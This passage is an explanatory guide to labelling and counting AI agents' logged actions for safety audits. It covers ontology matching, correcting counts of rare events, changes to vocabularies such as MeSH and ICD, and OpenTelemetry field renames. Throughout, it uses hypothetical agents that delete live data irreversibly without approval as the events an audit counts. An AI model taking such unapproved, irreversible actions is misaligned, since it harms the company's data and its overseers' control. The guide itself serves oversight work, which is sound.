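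4. A model or a person picks the candidate that fits, or decides that none does.
5. The software stores the link between the label and the term.

*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a link as two entities, the relation between them and a confidence, usually a number from 0 to 1. The relation determines what an auditor can do with the link.

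| Label in the records | Vocabulary term | Meaning of the label, compared with the term | How to count its entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| purge | data deletion | exactly the same | count all |
| drop table | data deletion | narrower | count all |
| storage reset | data deletion | close | check a sample first |
| storage change | data deletion | broader | read each one |

If the software stored only that these four labels "match" data deletion, nobody could later leave out the doubtful ones.

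A label such as "cleanup", which covers both deletions and moves, can't be correctly mapped to either term. Suppose 120 of its 200 entries were deletions and 80 were moves. Mapping the label to "data deletion" adds 80 false deletions, and mapping it to "data move" misses 120 real ones. The mapper needs the rest of each entry, especially the tool's arguments and result, to tell deletions from moves.

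Reading every entry takes far more work than mapping a few thousand distinct labels once. A sensible compromise is to read 30 random entries under each common label. If those entries include two kinds of event, the team maps that label's entries one by one. If all 30 are alike, the team can map the label as a whole, although up to about 10% of its entries could still be something else.

### How 14 million tags became 33,000 concepts

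The largest recent example of such a pipeline labelled text for training a language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) had a Mistral model write free tags for 44 million short passages from web pages, papers, code and other sources. The model produced about 500 million tags, of which nearly 14 million were distinct. Only about a million of those appeared more than 15 times.

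| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | nearly 14 million tags |
| Clean the spelling, embed the tags and group similar ones | 80,000 clusters |
| Discard clusters that a model rated as incoherent | about 63,000 clusters |
| Have a model name the clusters, then merge near-duplicates | about 39,000 concepts |
| Repeat the merging with looser settings | over 33,000 concepts |

The researchers chose the number of clusters by trying nine values between 100 and 100,000. Coherence stopped improving much somewhere between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters. Their final total of 33,732 seems to include about 126 labels that they had listed in advance for things like tone.

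To check the result, a model rated 12.2 million concept-passage pairs from 1 to 5. It gave 98% of them at least a 2, the score for a concept that is minimally present. That is a low bar, and concepts that the pipeline failed to assign wouldn't lower the score, so an auditor would learn little about recall.

In a separate test, people saw only the words most typical of a concept and tried to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and mostly noise in 17%. When others compared the names without knowing who had written them, they rated the model's names about as highly as the human-written ones.

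The filter discarded about 17,000 of 80,000 clusters, which is a concern for an audit because odd labels for rare events could easily end up in a cluster that makes no sense as a whole. LabelMate's clustering had a similar weakness, since it dropped rare labels before grouping the rest. A safety team should keep such labels, mark them "unmapped" and read them.

The pipeline also embedded each distinct tag once, without the passage it came from, so every use of "cleanup" would have led to the same concept. Madsen and colleagues then trained another model to choose concepts from the passage itself, which could in principle separate the two uses. Its choices averaged 2.94 on new passages, compared with 3.50 for the tag-based concepts. The model had also learned from those concepts, so it may have picked up some of their confusions.

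### Replacing invented headings with valid ones

Librarians have tried a simpler kind of mapping on subject headings. Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, gave a small Llama model the titles and abstracts of 2,100 books and asked it for their Library of Congress subject headings. The model often invented headings. Software then replaced each invented heading with the most similar of about 318,500 valid ones, and the researchers compared the results with the headings cataloguers had assigned.

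| Instruction to the model | Headings per book, after | Recall, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 15 | 43%, 52% | 8%, 9% |
| three rounds of suggestions | 30 | 51%, 63% | 4%, 5% |
| a number predicted for each book | 3 | 29%, 36% | 21%, 26% |

The replacement is worthwhile because it raised recall by 7 to 12 points with almost no downside. It helped less after the researchers had trained the model on catalogue records, when recall rose from 52% to 57% and precision stayed at 6%.

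Precision stayed low even with the tightest limit, when about three in four headings differed from the cataloguers'. Liu and colleagues point out that a different heading isn't necessarily wrong, but many of these probably were.

Like constrained decoding, replacing free labels with valid headings makes mistakes harder to spot, because the software always took the nearest heading, however distant. A company would do better to set a minimum similarity, leave labels that fall below it unmapped, and store the agent's original wording next to every replacement.

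### Sorting conversations by occupational task

The Anthropic Economic Index, a project that tracks how people use Claude, maps whole conversations to an official list without needing free labels. For its first paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched more than four million conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes almost 20,000 tasks.

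That is too many tasks to show a model at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree and had the model choose a branch at each level. This keeps each list of options short, but errors compound across levels. If a model is right 95% of the time at each of three levels, it reaches the right task 86% of the time, and after a wrong choice at the top level, it can no longer reach the right task.

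An official list lets researchers combine their counts with other data, such as the wages in each occupation. But O*NET describes paid human work and wasn't designed to audit software. A task such as maintaining a database would cover both an agent that tidied up a table and one that destroyed it. Before borrowing a list, a company should check that it makes the distinctions its auditors need.

### Matching one vocabulary to another

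If two of the company's suppliers use different vocabularies for agent actions, the team has to link the two lists. Computer scientists call this ontology matching. It takes two ontologies and produces a set of links between their entries, usually between entries that mean the same thing.

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared ontology-matching systems since 2004. Its 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participants (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*). The organisers calculate each system's precision and recall against a reference alignment, a set of links that they treat as correct.

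LogMap, an established system, compares names and structure and removes links that would lead to logical contradictions. A variant called LogMapBio also uses other medical ontologies, since two entries that both match a third probably match each other. Neither uses a language model, but LogMapLLM uses one only for the pairs that LogMap cannot settle with confidence.

*GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) uses language models throughout. One model writes a definition for every concept, and software embeds the definitions and finds the ten closest candidates for each concept. A second model answers YES or NO to whether each pair matches. The system keeps pairs whose embedding similarity and probability of YES are both at least 0.9, then adds links between entries with identical names.

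The table gives F1 scores on OAEI's medical track. The first three columns are 2025 results from *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), but GenOM used the 2024 version of the data.

| What the two ontologies describe | LogMap | LogMapBio | LogMapLLM | GenOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diseases (NCIT and DOID) | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.901 |
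| rare and inherited diseases | 0.589 | 0.715 | 0.626 | 0.726 |
| parts of the body | 0.651 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.771 |
| tumours | 0.736 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| drugs | 0.745 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.754 |
| average | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.751 | 0.785 |

Among the ten participants in 2025, LogMapBio ranked first overall and LogMapLLM second. Good background knowledge can evidently help as much as a language model. A list of synonyms collected from the company's own records might provide that knowledge.

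GenOM has the highest average. Using the official OAEI scores, it is 0.034 above LogMapLLM, although LogMapLLM is ahead on three of the five tasks. Song and colleagues report a larger advantage of 0.071 because they took LogMapLLM's scores from a paper that had counted differently from OAEI.

The 2026 OAEI campaign includes a track for defence and intelligence vocabularies, which may be a useful test outside medicine (OAEI, 2026). OAEI scheduled the campaign's results for 30 September.

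### A model as a second opinion

In the LogMapLLM experiments, Lushnei and colleagues tested how well a model judges difficult pairs. For each of nine matching tasks, they gave the model only the roughly 1,000 pairs that LogMap could not classify confidently. The model received both names in a pair, their synonyms and a broader category for each, and answered whether the names meant the same thing.

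The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct pairs and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap on its own accepted 85% of the correct pairs but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones. The model affected the final result about as much as a simulated expert who is wrong 20% of the time. Across all nine tasks, average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851 and recall fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.683.

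This suggests a cheap way for the company to divide the work. Software links the obvious labels, a model judges the uncertain ones, and people read those that matter most. A small test in *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) supports leaving the hardest cases to people or formal rules. A Qwen model got 6 of 12 links between high-level ontologies right, finding the easy ones but failing where the answer depended on a basic assumption behind the ontology. Twelve links are too few to give a reliable rate, but the paper's conclusion that such a model is reasonable at proposing candidates but poor at judging them seems fair.

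### What a reference alignment can show

A high score shows that a system finds the links somebody else recorded, so its value depends on who recorded them. People curated the links for OAEI's anatomy track by hand, while the organisers extracted those for the medical track from two existing resources, Mondo and UMLS. If a system finds a correct link that Mondo lacks, the link counts as an error and lowers the system's precision.

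One version of the conference track's reference records uncertainty by scoring each link with the share of people in a group who agreed with it. When evaluating, the organisers either count links with at least 50% agreement as correct or use the shares as weights. A safety team could do the same with labels that its members dispute.

Many reference alignments are public, so a language model may have seen the answers in training. Lushnei and colleagues tested this by giving a model only the entries' identifiers, without their names. The model did no better than chance, which is some evidence against memorisation, but it may still have seen the links in another form. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) also accepts some results on trust, without running the system itself.

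Most OAEI tracks test only whether two entries mean the same thing. Broader and narrower links are much harder to find. In the 2025 track for these links, LogMap scored highest of three systems, with an F1 of 0.20. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompt that had worked on OAEI's data lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. The prompt also failed on broader and narrower links. An auditor needs these links to decide whether they can count all the entries under a label such as "storage change".

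Medical ontologies are also easier to map than agents' labels. Their entries usually have synonyms and a place in a hierarchy, while a label like "cleanup" has neither. A model could write a definition for the label, as in GenOM, but the definition would be a guess if the model couldn't see the record.

### Records with the same structure

The same problem arises when a company converts the logs of several agents to one format. After reviewing 90 studies, Wang and colleagues conclude that records with the same structure can have different meanings. Suppose one supplier's "delete" erases a file and another's moves it to a recycle bin. A converter can label both "deletion", and the combined log will look uniform even though the actions differ.

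The survey also finds that structuring the same record twice may produce different labels or different boundaries between events. Different boundaries affect counts even when the labels agree. For example, one pass may record a failed attempt to delete a file and its retry as one deletion, and the next pass may record them as two. The survey doesn't give a rate for these differences, so a company would have to measure it by running its own converter twice on the same records.

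Most systems in the survey convert logs afterwards with fixed rules, which someone has to extend for every new format. FOAP instead has a language model convert events while the agent is running. It handles changed formats better, but Wang and colleagues report that its prototype failed more often as events became more varied. It also slowed down when events were more complex or more of them arrived at once.

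FOAP's most useful feature for an auditor is that it keeps the raw events next to the converted ones. If the model labels a move to the recycle bin as a deletion, the team can correct the entry months later, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the converted log.

### Counting one event in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 of the company's million tool calls deleted live data, and a mapper finds 90% of them but wrongly marks 1% of the other calls as deletions.

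| | Real deletions | Other calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Marked as deletions | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |

The mapper classified 99% of all calls correctly, but only 900 of the 10,890 calls it marked are real, a precision of 8%. The raw count is almost eleven times the true number. With the same error rates and the 40 unapproved, irreversible deletions from the earlier example, the mapper would mark about 10,036 calls, 250 times the true number, and only 36 of them would be real.

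If the team knows the mapper's error rates, it can correct the total. The share of calls that the mapper marks is

marked share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share),

and solving this for the true share gives

true share = (marked share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 1,000 deletions, which is the correct number.

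In practice, the team has to estimate the false-alarm rate from a sample that people check by hand. If they read 10,000 calls that weren't deletions and find that the mapper marked 100 of them as deletions, their estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 1.2%. The corrected count would be about 3,240 at the low end of that range and about −1,250 at the high end. To know the count to within 200, they would have to read about 1.2 million calls, more than the company has.

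The correction fails because deletions are rarer than false alarms, so a tiny error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the corrected count by more than the number of real deletions. It would work well for an action that makes up 20% of all calls. It also fails when the error rates differ between the hand-checked sample and the records, for example because a new agent writes differently.

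Sampling the marked and unmarked calls separately works better for rare events. If people read 500 of the 10,890 marked calls and find 41 real deletions, then about 890 of all the marked calls are real deletions, with a plausible range of 630 to 1,150. The other 100 or so deletions are among the 989,110 unmarked calls, and a sample of 10,000 of those would contain about one. Finding one would mean that the mapper could have missed anywhere from a few deletions to about 550. The estimated total is still uncertain, but much less so than with the formula.

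A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another mapper with the same error rates reads only the 10,890 marked calls, it keeps 810 real deletions and about 100 others, for a precision of 89%. This assumes that the two mappers make unrelated mistakes, but two language models may well misread the same ambiguous commands, so the team should still have people read a sample of the remaining calls.

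### Reading the raw records at query time

A controlled vocabulary might be unnecessary if a model can read the original records whenever someone asks a question. Librarians and doctors needed fixed terms largely because nobody could reread every book or patient file for each query, so the case for doing without them is stronger now.

A controlled vocabulary also fixes its distinctions before anyone knows what questions people will ask. If an auditor wants to know how often agents deleted something after misreading a file name, no term in the company's vocabulary will help, but the raw commands and results might. She can give the model that reads them her whole definition, including whether a standing permission counts as approval, and the model can recognise "purge", "wipe" and "DROP TABLE" without a table of synonyms.

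The same argument applies to the links between concepts. Someone who records only that "storage change" is "broader" than data deletion leaves out most of what they know. They could instead write, "Agents use this for deletions and for resizing disks, and the backup agent uses it only for resizing." A language model can apply that sentence to a new record, while a program that can process only "broader" can't.

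Having a small model read raw logs is affordable for a yearly audit, although *REGAL* (2026), a proposal for giving agents access to company data, lists prohibitive token costs among its reasons for not feeding raw logs to models. Lushnei and colleagues paid $0.01 to $0.04 per 1,000 short questions with small commercial models. At that price, judging a million calls would cost $10 to $40. If each call needed 10,000 tokens of context, the bill at $0.15 per million tokens would be about $1,500. That would be too expensive for a dashboard that updates every hour, and larger models cost more. With a limit of 2,000 requests a minute, the run would take over eight hours, while a search for a stored label takes seconds.

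A model can do worse with raw text than without it. In *Open Ontologies* (2026), a model had an F1 of 0.431 without an ontology file, 0.323 when it read the raw file, and 0.717 when it had tools for querying the file's structure. An ontology file is very different from an agent's log, but the result is a reason to test whether more text helps.

Repeatability is a more serious problem. Repeated runs of one model gave almost identical overall results on the matching tasks, but even small differences may matter for rare events. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1% between two runs over the million calls, the second run wrongly marks 999 more calls, about as many as there are real deletions. The wording of the question also affects the result. If one auditor asks about "deleted" data and another about "lost" data, each will get a plausible count of slightly different events.

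*REGAL* notes that an organisation's logs may not define the terms it uses. Someone still has to decide whether a partly restored database counts as an irreversible loss, write the decision down and use it again next year. A team that saves this definition with the question it asks of the logs has in effect written a scope note, and a dozen such notes form a small controlled vocabulary.

Changing the model can change the count even if the question stays the same. In the anatomy task, Lushnei and colleagues gave several versions of Gemini Flash the same prompt and the same 259 uncertain pairs, of which 165 were correct.

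| Model | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 164 | 64 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 164 | 55 | 219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 157 | 24 | 181 |

The newest version was clearly the most accurate, but its total was a fifth lower than the oldest version's, even though the data hadn't changed.

If the company has kept readable records, the team can have the new model read both years. The team should store each verdict with the question, the model version and the entry's identifier, so an auditor can see which verdicts account for the difference.

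Stored labels and raw text therefore suit different questions. For events that the company counts every year, such as irreversible deletions, the team needs a fixed term, a hand-checked sample and a label on every entry. For a question that nobody foresaw, a model can search the raw text for examples, and people can read what it finds. If the same question comes up again, the team should probably add a term for it to the list.

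## Changing the vocabulary without losing the past

Adding a term to the list takes a minute, but last year's records won't contain it. A company has to change the list anyway, because its agents gain tools and abilities that nobody foresaw. Agents that start sending invoices need new action types, and "delete" becomes too vague once some databases keep dropped tables for 30 days. The National Library of Medicine revises its Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) every year, and the 2026 edition added 160 headings.

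### Adding, renaming, splitting, merging and retiring terms

| Change | Example | Old entries | A query that spans the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | "set expiry" | stay under "edit" or "other" | finds only new cases |
| rename | "data deletion" becomes "data removal" | software can replace the term | finds everything, if the old name points to the new one |
| split | "delete" becomes two terms | someone has to reread them | finds the total, but not the two parts |
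| merge | "file deletion" and "table drop" become one term | software can replace both | finds everything, but can't separate the two kinds |
| retire | "tape backup" | keep the term | finds only old cases |

An older guide, the National Library of Medicine's *Annual MEDLINE®/PubMed® Year-End Processing Activities (YEP)*, has real examples of most of these. MeSH gained the heading "Abdominal Fat" in 2006. A few months earlier, a search for those words had found 5,573 articles that already had MeSH headings, and the library didn't add the new heading to any of them. Anyone who wants the older articles must also search for "Adipose Tissue", which brings in articles about fat elsewhere in the body. MSK Library confirms in its advice on the 2025 revision that the National Library of Medicine still doesn't usually re-index old articles.

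Renaming is much easier. When "Pineal Body" became "Pineal Gland" in 2003, the library replaced the heading on every article back to 1966 and kept the old name as a lead-in term, so a search for either name returned the same articles. In the same year it replaced "Actinobacteria Group" with "Actinobacteria" but didn't keep the old heading as a lead-in term, so searches for it no longer returned anything.

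Splitting a heading takes human work. In 2005, the library replaced "Seals" with "Seals, Earless" on all articles, then looked for those that were about fur seals or sea lions and corrected their headings. It also stopped "Seals" from leading to any heading, because the word was ambiguous.

Merging labels is hard to undo. In 2004 and 2005, the library merged five types of review article, such as "Review, Multicase", into "Review". If a company's software overwrites the old labels when it merges them, anyone who later needs the distinction has to reread the entries. Storing the new label next to the old one avoids this problem.

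Retired terms can produce misleading zeros. According to the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026), the publication type "Clinical Conference" stays on old articles and remains searchable, but new articles won't receive it. A yearly count of articles with that type will therefore fall to zero, regardless of the number of clinical conferences. A chart of agent actions should end a retired term's line on the date the company retired the term, rather than continue it at zero.

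Giving an old name a new meaning is the most dangerous change. In 2004, MeSH moved the articles under "Tonometry" to "Tonometry, Ocular" and made "Tonometry" a lead-in term for "Manometry". A search for "Tonometry" still worked, but it led to a different subject. The rule against reusing codes should therefore apply to names too.

### "Delete" becomes two terms in month seven

Suppose a company begins the year using the term "delete" for every deletion. At the start of July, its safety team splits the term into "reversible deletion" and "irreversible deletion". The records for January to June contain 480 entries labelled "delete". Those for July to December contain 468 reversible deletions and 52 irreversible ones.

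In January, an auditor asks how many irreversible deletions there were last year. A search for the new term returns 52, which covers only six months but could be mistaken for a yearly total. The team could give her several other answers.

| Method | First half | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| search for the new term only | 0 | 52 |
| report the first half as unknown | 0 to 480 | 52 to 532 |
| assume the same share as in the second half (10%) | about 48 | about 100 |
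| reread 120 random old entries and find 12 irreversible | about 26 to 70 | about 78 to 122 |
| reread all 480, find 39 irreversible and 30 unclear | 39 to 69 | 91 to 121 |

The range of 52 to 532 is too wide to be useful, but it is the only answer that follows from the labels alone. The estimate of 100 assumes that the share of irreversible deletions didn't change mid-year. This is doubtful, since teams often split a term because something has changed.

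US emergency departments had the same problem in October 2020, when one diagnosis code for synthetic opioids was split into separate codes for fentanyl, tramadol and other synthetic opioids. In *Analysis of trends and usage of ICD-10-CM discharge diagnosis codes for poisonings*, Casillas, Scholl and colleagues (2022) counted 9,787 overdose visits under the old code in the year before the split. They counted 13,551 under the new codes in the year after, and 10,281 of those (76%) involved fentanyl.

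The codes don't show how many visits in the first year involved fentanyl. If the share was 76%, as in the second year, there were about 7,400 such visits, and the number rose by 38%. But during the second year, fentanyl visits grew by about 6% a month, while the other two groups showed no clear change. If the number of visits without fentanyl was the same in both years, only about 6,500 visits in the first year involved fentanyl, and the rise was 58%. Casillas and colleagues also suspect that the old code hid part of the increase.

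Rereading old entries is better than either assumption, if the evidence still exists. To decide whether a deletion in February was reversible, the team needs to know which backups existed then. If the backup system keeps its own log for only 90 days, many of the 480 entries will be labelled "cannot tell". The same labeller should judge both halves of the year.

The team can still count all deletions after the split if it keeps "delete" as a broader term above the two new ones. A search for "delete" and everything under it then returns all 1,000 entries. If the team removes the term from the search software, even this count becomes wrong.

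### What happened when American hospitals changed codes

In October 2015, American hospitals and doctors moved from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the US versions of the international classification of diseases. The number of available codes rose from about 14,600 to about 71,500. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99.8% of diagnoses in the insurance records it examined already used the new codes in the first month. Patients' health can't have changed much overnight, so a sudden jump in a diagnosis that month is probably due to the change in codes.

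In *Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome and Maternal Opioid-Related Diagnoses*, Ko, Hirai and colleagues (2021) looked for such jumps in opioid diagnoses among women in hospital to give birth. They fitted separate trends to the quarters before and after the switch, using a national sample from 2013 to 2017.

| Diagnoses counted after the switch | Jump in the rate |
|---|---|
| opioid use disorder | −11% |
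| the same, plus long-term use of opioid painkillers | no clear change |
| the same, plus unspecified opioid use | +20% |

ICD-9-CM had no codes for long-term or unspecified use, so all three rows start from the same old count of dependence and abuse. An analyst could report that opioid problems among these women fell, stayed level or rose, depending on which new codes she included. Ko and colleagues think that some patients who would once have received a dependence code now received the long-term use code, although the coding rules treat dependence and long-term use as different things. They can't confirm that the old and new codes apply to the same patients, and they can't rule out that doctors got better at recognising the disorder.

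Recorded withdrawal in newborns showed no jump, although its coding changed too. The old code also covered newborns withdrawing from drugs they had received as treatment, so the researchers had to exclude possible cases. ICD-10-CM has a separate code for these. A change of vocabulary can therefore disrupt one count and leave a closely related one intact, so a company has to check each term that matters.

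Grouping codes into broader categories doesn't always help. Ellis and colleagues tested three grouping systems on the records of more than 18 million privately insured people. In two of the systems, about 16% of the categories rose or fell by at least 20% when the codes changed. Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in a system used to set payments to insurers, but barely changed in another. The payment system began counting a type of heart attack in 2015 that the other had counted all along.

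In the same payment system, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% and diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. Under the old codes, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar separately, and the software didn't necessarily connect them. ICD-10-CM has one code for the combination, which the software counts as a complication. An agent vocabulary could cause a similar jump by replacing two labels, such as "data deletion" and "failed restore", with one combined term.

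The third system sorted all diagnoses into just 19 chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and no chapter changed by 20% or more. This is some evidence that the broadest terms are the safest for comparisons over long periods, although records labeled only "circulatory disease" can't be used to answer a question about heart attacks.

### Crosswalks and chains of crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that translates terms from one vocabulary to another, or from one version of a vocabulary to another. The National Library of Medicine publishes a partial crosswalk for MeSH. Its *MeSH 2025 Update* lists replaced terms and includes the changes from 2023 and 2024, so a program can use it to update saved searches.

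Translation works well when each old term has exactly one successor. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of ICD-9-CM codes have a one-to-one counterpart in ICD-10-CM. A one-to-many link, such as the one from "delete" to its two successors, only narrows the choice of new term for an older entry. Translating newer terms into older ones is safe here, because both successors translate into "delete". To compare deletions before and after July, the auditor should therefore translate the newer entries into the older term.

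SNOMED CT, the clinical vocabulary, keeps the code of a retired concept and records why the concept was retired and what, if anything, should take its place. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components* lists the permitted links. These are the main ones:

| Reason for retiring the concept | Link to successors |
|---|---|
| duplicate | same as one other concept |
| error in the name that affects its meaning | replaced by one concept |
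| ambiguous | possibly equivalent to one or more concepts |
| joins two conditions with "and" or "with" | partially equivalent to each, and all of them apply |
| outdated | replaced by one, possibly replaced by several, or no successor |
| meaning unknown | no successor |

The old term "delete" would count as ambiguous here. With that link in place, the search software could give the auditor 52 certain cases and 480 possible ones. A crosswalk that allowed only one successor would put all 480 under one new term, making the total either 52 or 532.

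Successors can themselves be retired, and SNOMED International has rules for the resulting chains. According to its *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO*, if concept A is possibly B or C, and B later turns out to be possibly D or E, then A is possibly C, D or E. According to its *Outdated Concept*, if B replaced A outright, and B later turns out to be possibly C or D, then A is possibly C or D too. A single uncertain link makes the whole chain uncertain, and the list of candidates can grow with every revision.

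A chain that picks one term at each step hides this doubt and accumulates mistakes. If each of three crosswalks translates 90% of entries correctly and their errors are independent, then

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.729,

so about 73% of the entries end up under the right term. Independence is a guess. If the same difficult entries go wrong every time, 90% stay correct, and if each step spoils different entries, only 70% do.

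The 90% also has to be a share of entries, not of terms. A crosswalk can map nine terms in ten correctly and still translate most entries wrongly if most entries use the tenth term.

A company can avoid chains of translations by keeping every entry's original label and translating it directly into the current version of the vocabulary. This takes more work, since by the tenth version the team must translate from nine older ones. Most terms won't have changed, though, so the team can concentrate on those that split or changed meaning.

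### When the software renames a field

A record's fields, field names or permitted values can also change over time. This is called schema drift, and it often comes with a routine software update. According to Greptime, every release of OpenTelemetry's conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part for generative AI. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name".

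OpenTelemetry tries to protect existing users with an opt-in switch. According to its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, recording software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old conventions as the default. An operator who wants the latest ones sets the variable OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN to "gen_ai_latest_experimental". The software then writes only the new version.

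An update therefore doesn't break anyone's dashboard without warning, but two teams in one company can use different field names indefinitely. Suppose agents running on one provider's models caused 40 data losses, 24 in teams that had opted in to the new names and 16 in teams that hadn't. A query on the new field finds only the 24, a query on the old field finds only the 16, and neither gives an error. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, warns of the same problem with service targets, where a query covers only the services on one side of a rename.

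The trend can be misleading too. If teams opt in one after another during the year, a chart based on the new field will show losses rising steadily, even if the true rate is constant.

Searching both fields fixes most of this, but the values may also have changed. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page gives the provider xAI as "xai" under the old field and "x_ai" under the new one. A query with the new field name but the old value will still not find that provider. The page also lists two old fields, for the text of prompts and answers, as removed with no current replacement.

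OpenTelemetry has a more general mechanism for such changes, described in its *Telemetry Schemas*. Software can attach a web address to the data it sends, and the address ends in the version number of the conventions the software followed. The address leads to a file that lists what changed between versions, and nobody may alter this file after publication. A program can use the file to rename old fields when it stores the data or when someone runs a query.

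These files can handle only simple changes. OpenTelemetry's *Schema File Format 1.1.0* allows only field renaming in the part that applies to all types of data. Renaming a field can't change the value "xai" to "x_ai" or split "delete" into two terms.

For now, companies can't rely on the mechanism even for renames, because OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Stability* places a moratorium on using it to provide stability. Recording software labelled stable must not change its existing output at all, while software labelled unstable may rename anything and doesn't have to include the address. The conventions for generative AI are still in development, so a company should expect names to change and set an alert for when an agent stops filling a field that the company's queries use.

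### Making the next change less damaging

The easiest precaution is to stamp every entry with the versions of the vocabulary and schema that applied. A 20-character stamp adds 20 megabytes per million entries. The entry's date is a poor substitute because labellers don't all switch to a new version on the same day. After the 2026 revision of MeSH, the National Library of Medicine expected its automatic indexer to keep assigning some terms from the 2025 version for two to three months while staff retrained it. A company that fine-tunes a model to label its records would have a similar delay.

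Nobody should delete a term or reuse its name. The list will therefore grow every year, and a longer list makes it harder for labellers to choose. The company can avoid this difficulty by hiding retired terms from labellers while keeping them in the search software, along with their scope notes and successors. Someone also has to maintain the links between retired terms and their successors.

When a term changes, the team can label new events with both the old and the new version for, say, a month. This produces a crosswalk based on real cases, which American hospitals lacked when they changed almost all their codes at once. The team should ask for the two labels separately, so that the first doesn't influence the second. The company records about 83,000 tool calls a month. At 10,000 tokens per call and the price of the small model in the earlier example, the second set of labels would cost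 about $125. Having people check the disagreements will probably cost much more.

A one-month overlap provides too few examples of rare events. If the company has 40 unapproved, irreversible deletions a year, a month will contain only three or four. For terms that describe rare events, the team should relabel every known case from past years. It also needs to test how consistently different labellers apply the new terms, as it did with the old ones.

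### Keeping the raw trace

Rereading depends on the raw trace, which is the full text of prompts, commands and results. Many companies won't have it, because OpenTelemetry's conventions make the chat history and the system instructions opt-in. A company that accepts the defaults may have nothing to reread when it splits the term "delete".

There are good reasons for the defaults. OpenTelemetry warns that chat history is likely to contain personal data and that tool call arguments and results may be sensitive. It also recommends against recording the full list of tool definitions by default, because it can be large. Software may include an option to filter or shorten messages, but a filter that removes file paths to protect customers could also remove the evidence of what an agent deleted.

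Storage is often the smaller problem. A million calls of 10,000 tokens each, at about four characters per token, produce roughly 40 gigabytes of text. The total grows quickly if the whole conversation is stored again with every call or if agents handle images.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with an audit. Raw traces are most useful for answering questions that nobody has asked yet, but privacy is a reason to keep personal data only for a known purpose and a limited time. Contracts with customers may also set a deletion date. If the company deletes raw traces after six months and splits the term "delete" in July, it has to reread January's entries immediately, because their traces are due for deletion first.

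A reasonable compromise is to keep all raw traces for a fixed period, under tight access controls. Before deleting them, the company can extract the facts it is likely to need if it later splits a term, such as whether a backup existed and who approved the action. It can keep the full text of serious incidents for longer, with customers' names replaced by codes, along with a small random sample of everything else. The sample would be enough to estimate what share of common actions falls under each of two new terms, but it would probably contain none of the rare losses that nobody noticed at the time.

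### Rerunning the same queries

After each change, the team should rerun the same queries on the same old records and compare the results with answers that people have already established as correct. A rename shouldn't change any result. After a split, a search for the broader term should return the same total as before. After a merge, the new total should equal the number of entries that had either old term. If the queries had included "Actinobacteria Group", that search would have returned zero results and revealed the missing lead-in term at once.

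Some queries should also run on the latest week's data, separately for each group of agents, because a team's recent switch to new field names can't be detected from old records. If a query for deletions suddenly returns zero for one group, that is a good reason to check the group's software before concluding that its agents have stopped deleting things.

Writing and checking twenty or thirty such queries might take a few days, and someone has to investigate every unexpected difference. The set should include the counts that go to auditors and at least one query for each serious rare term, because an error in a rare term hardly affects the overall totals.
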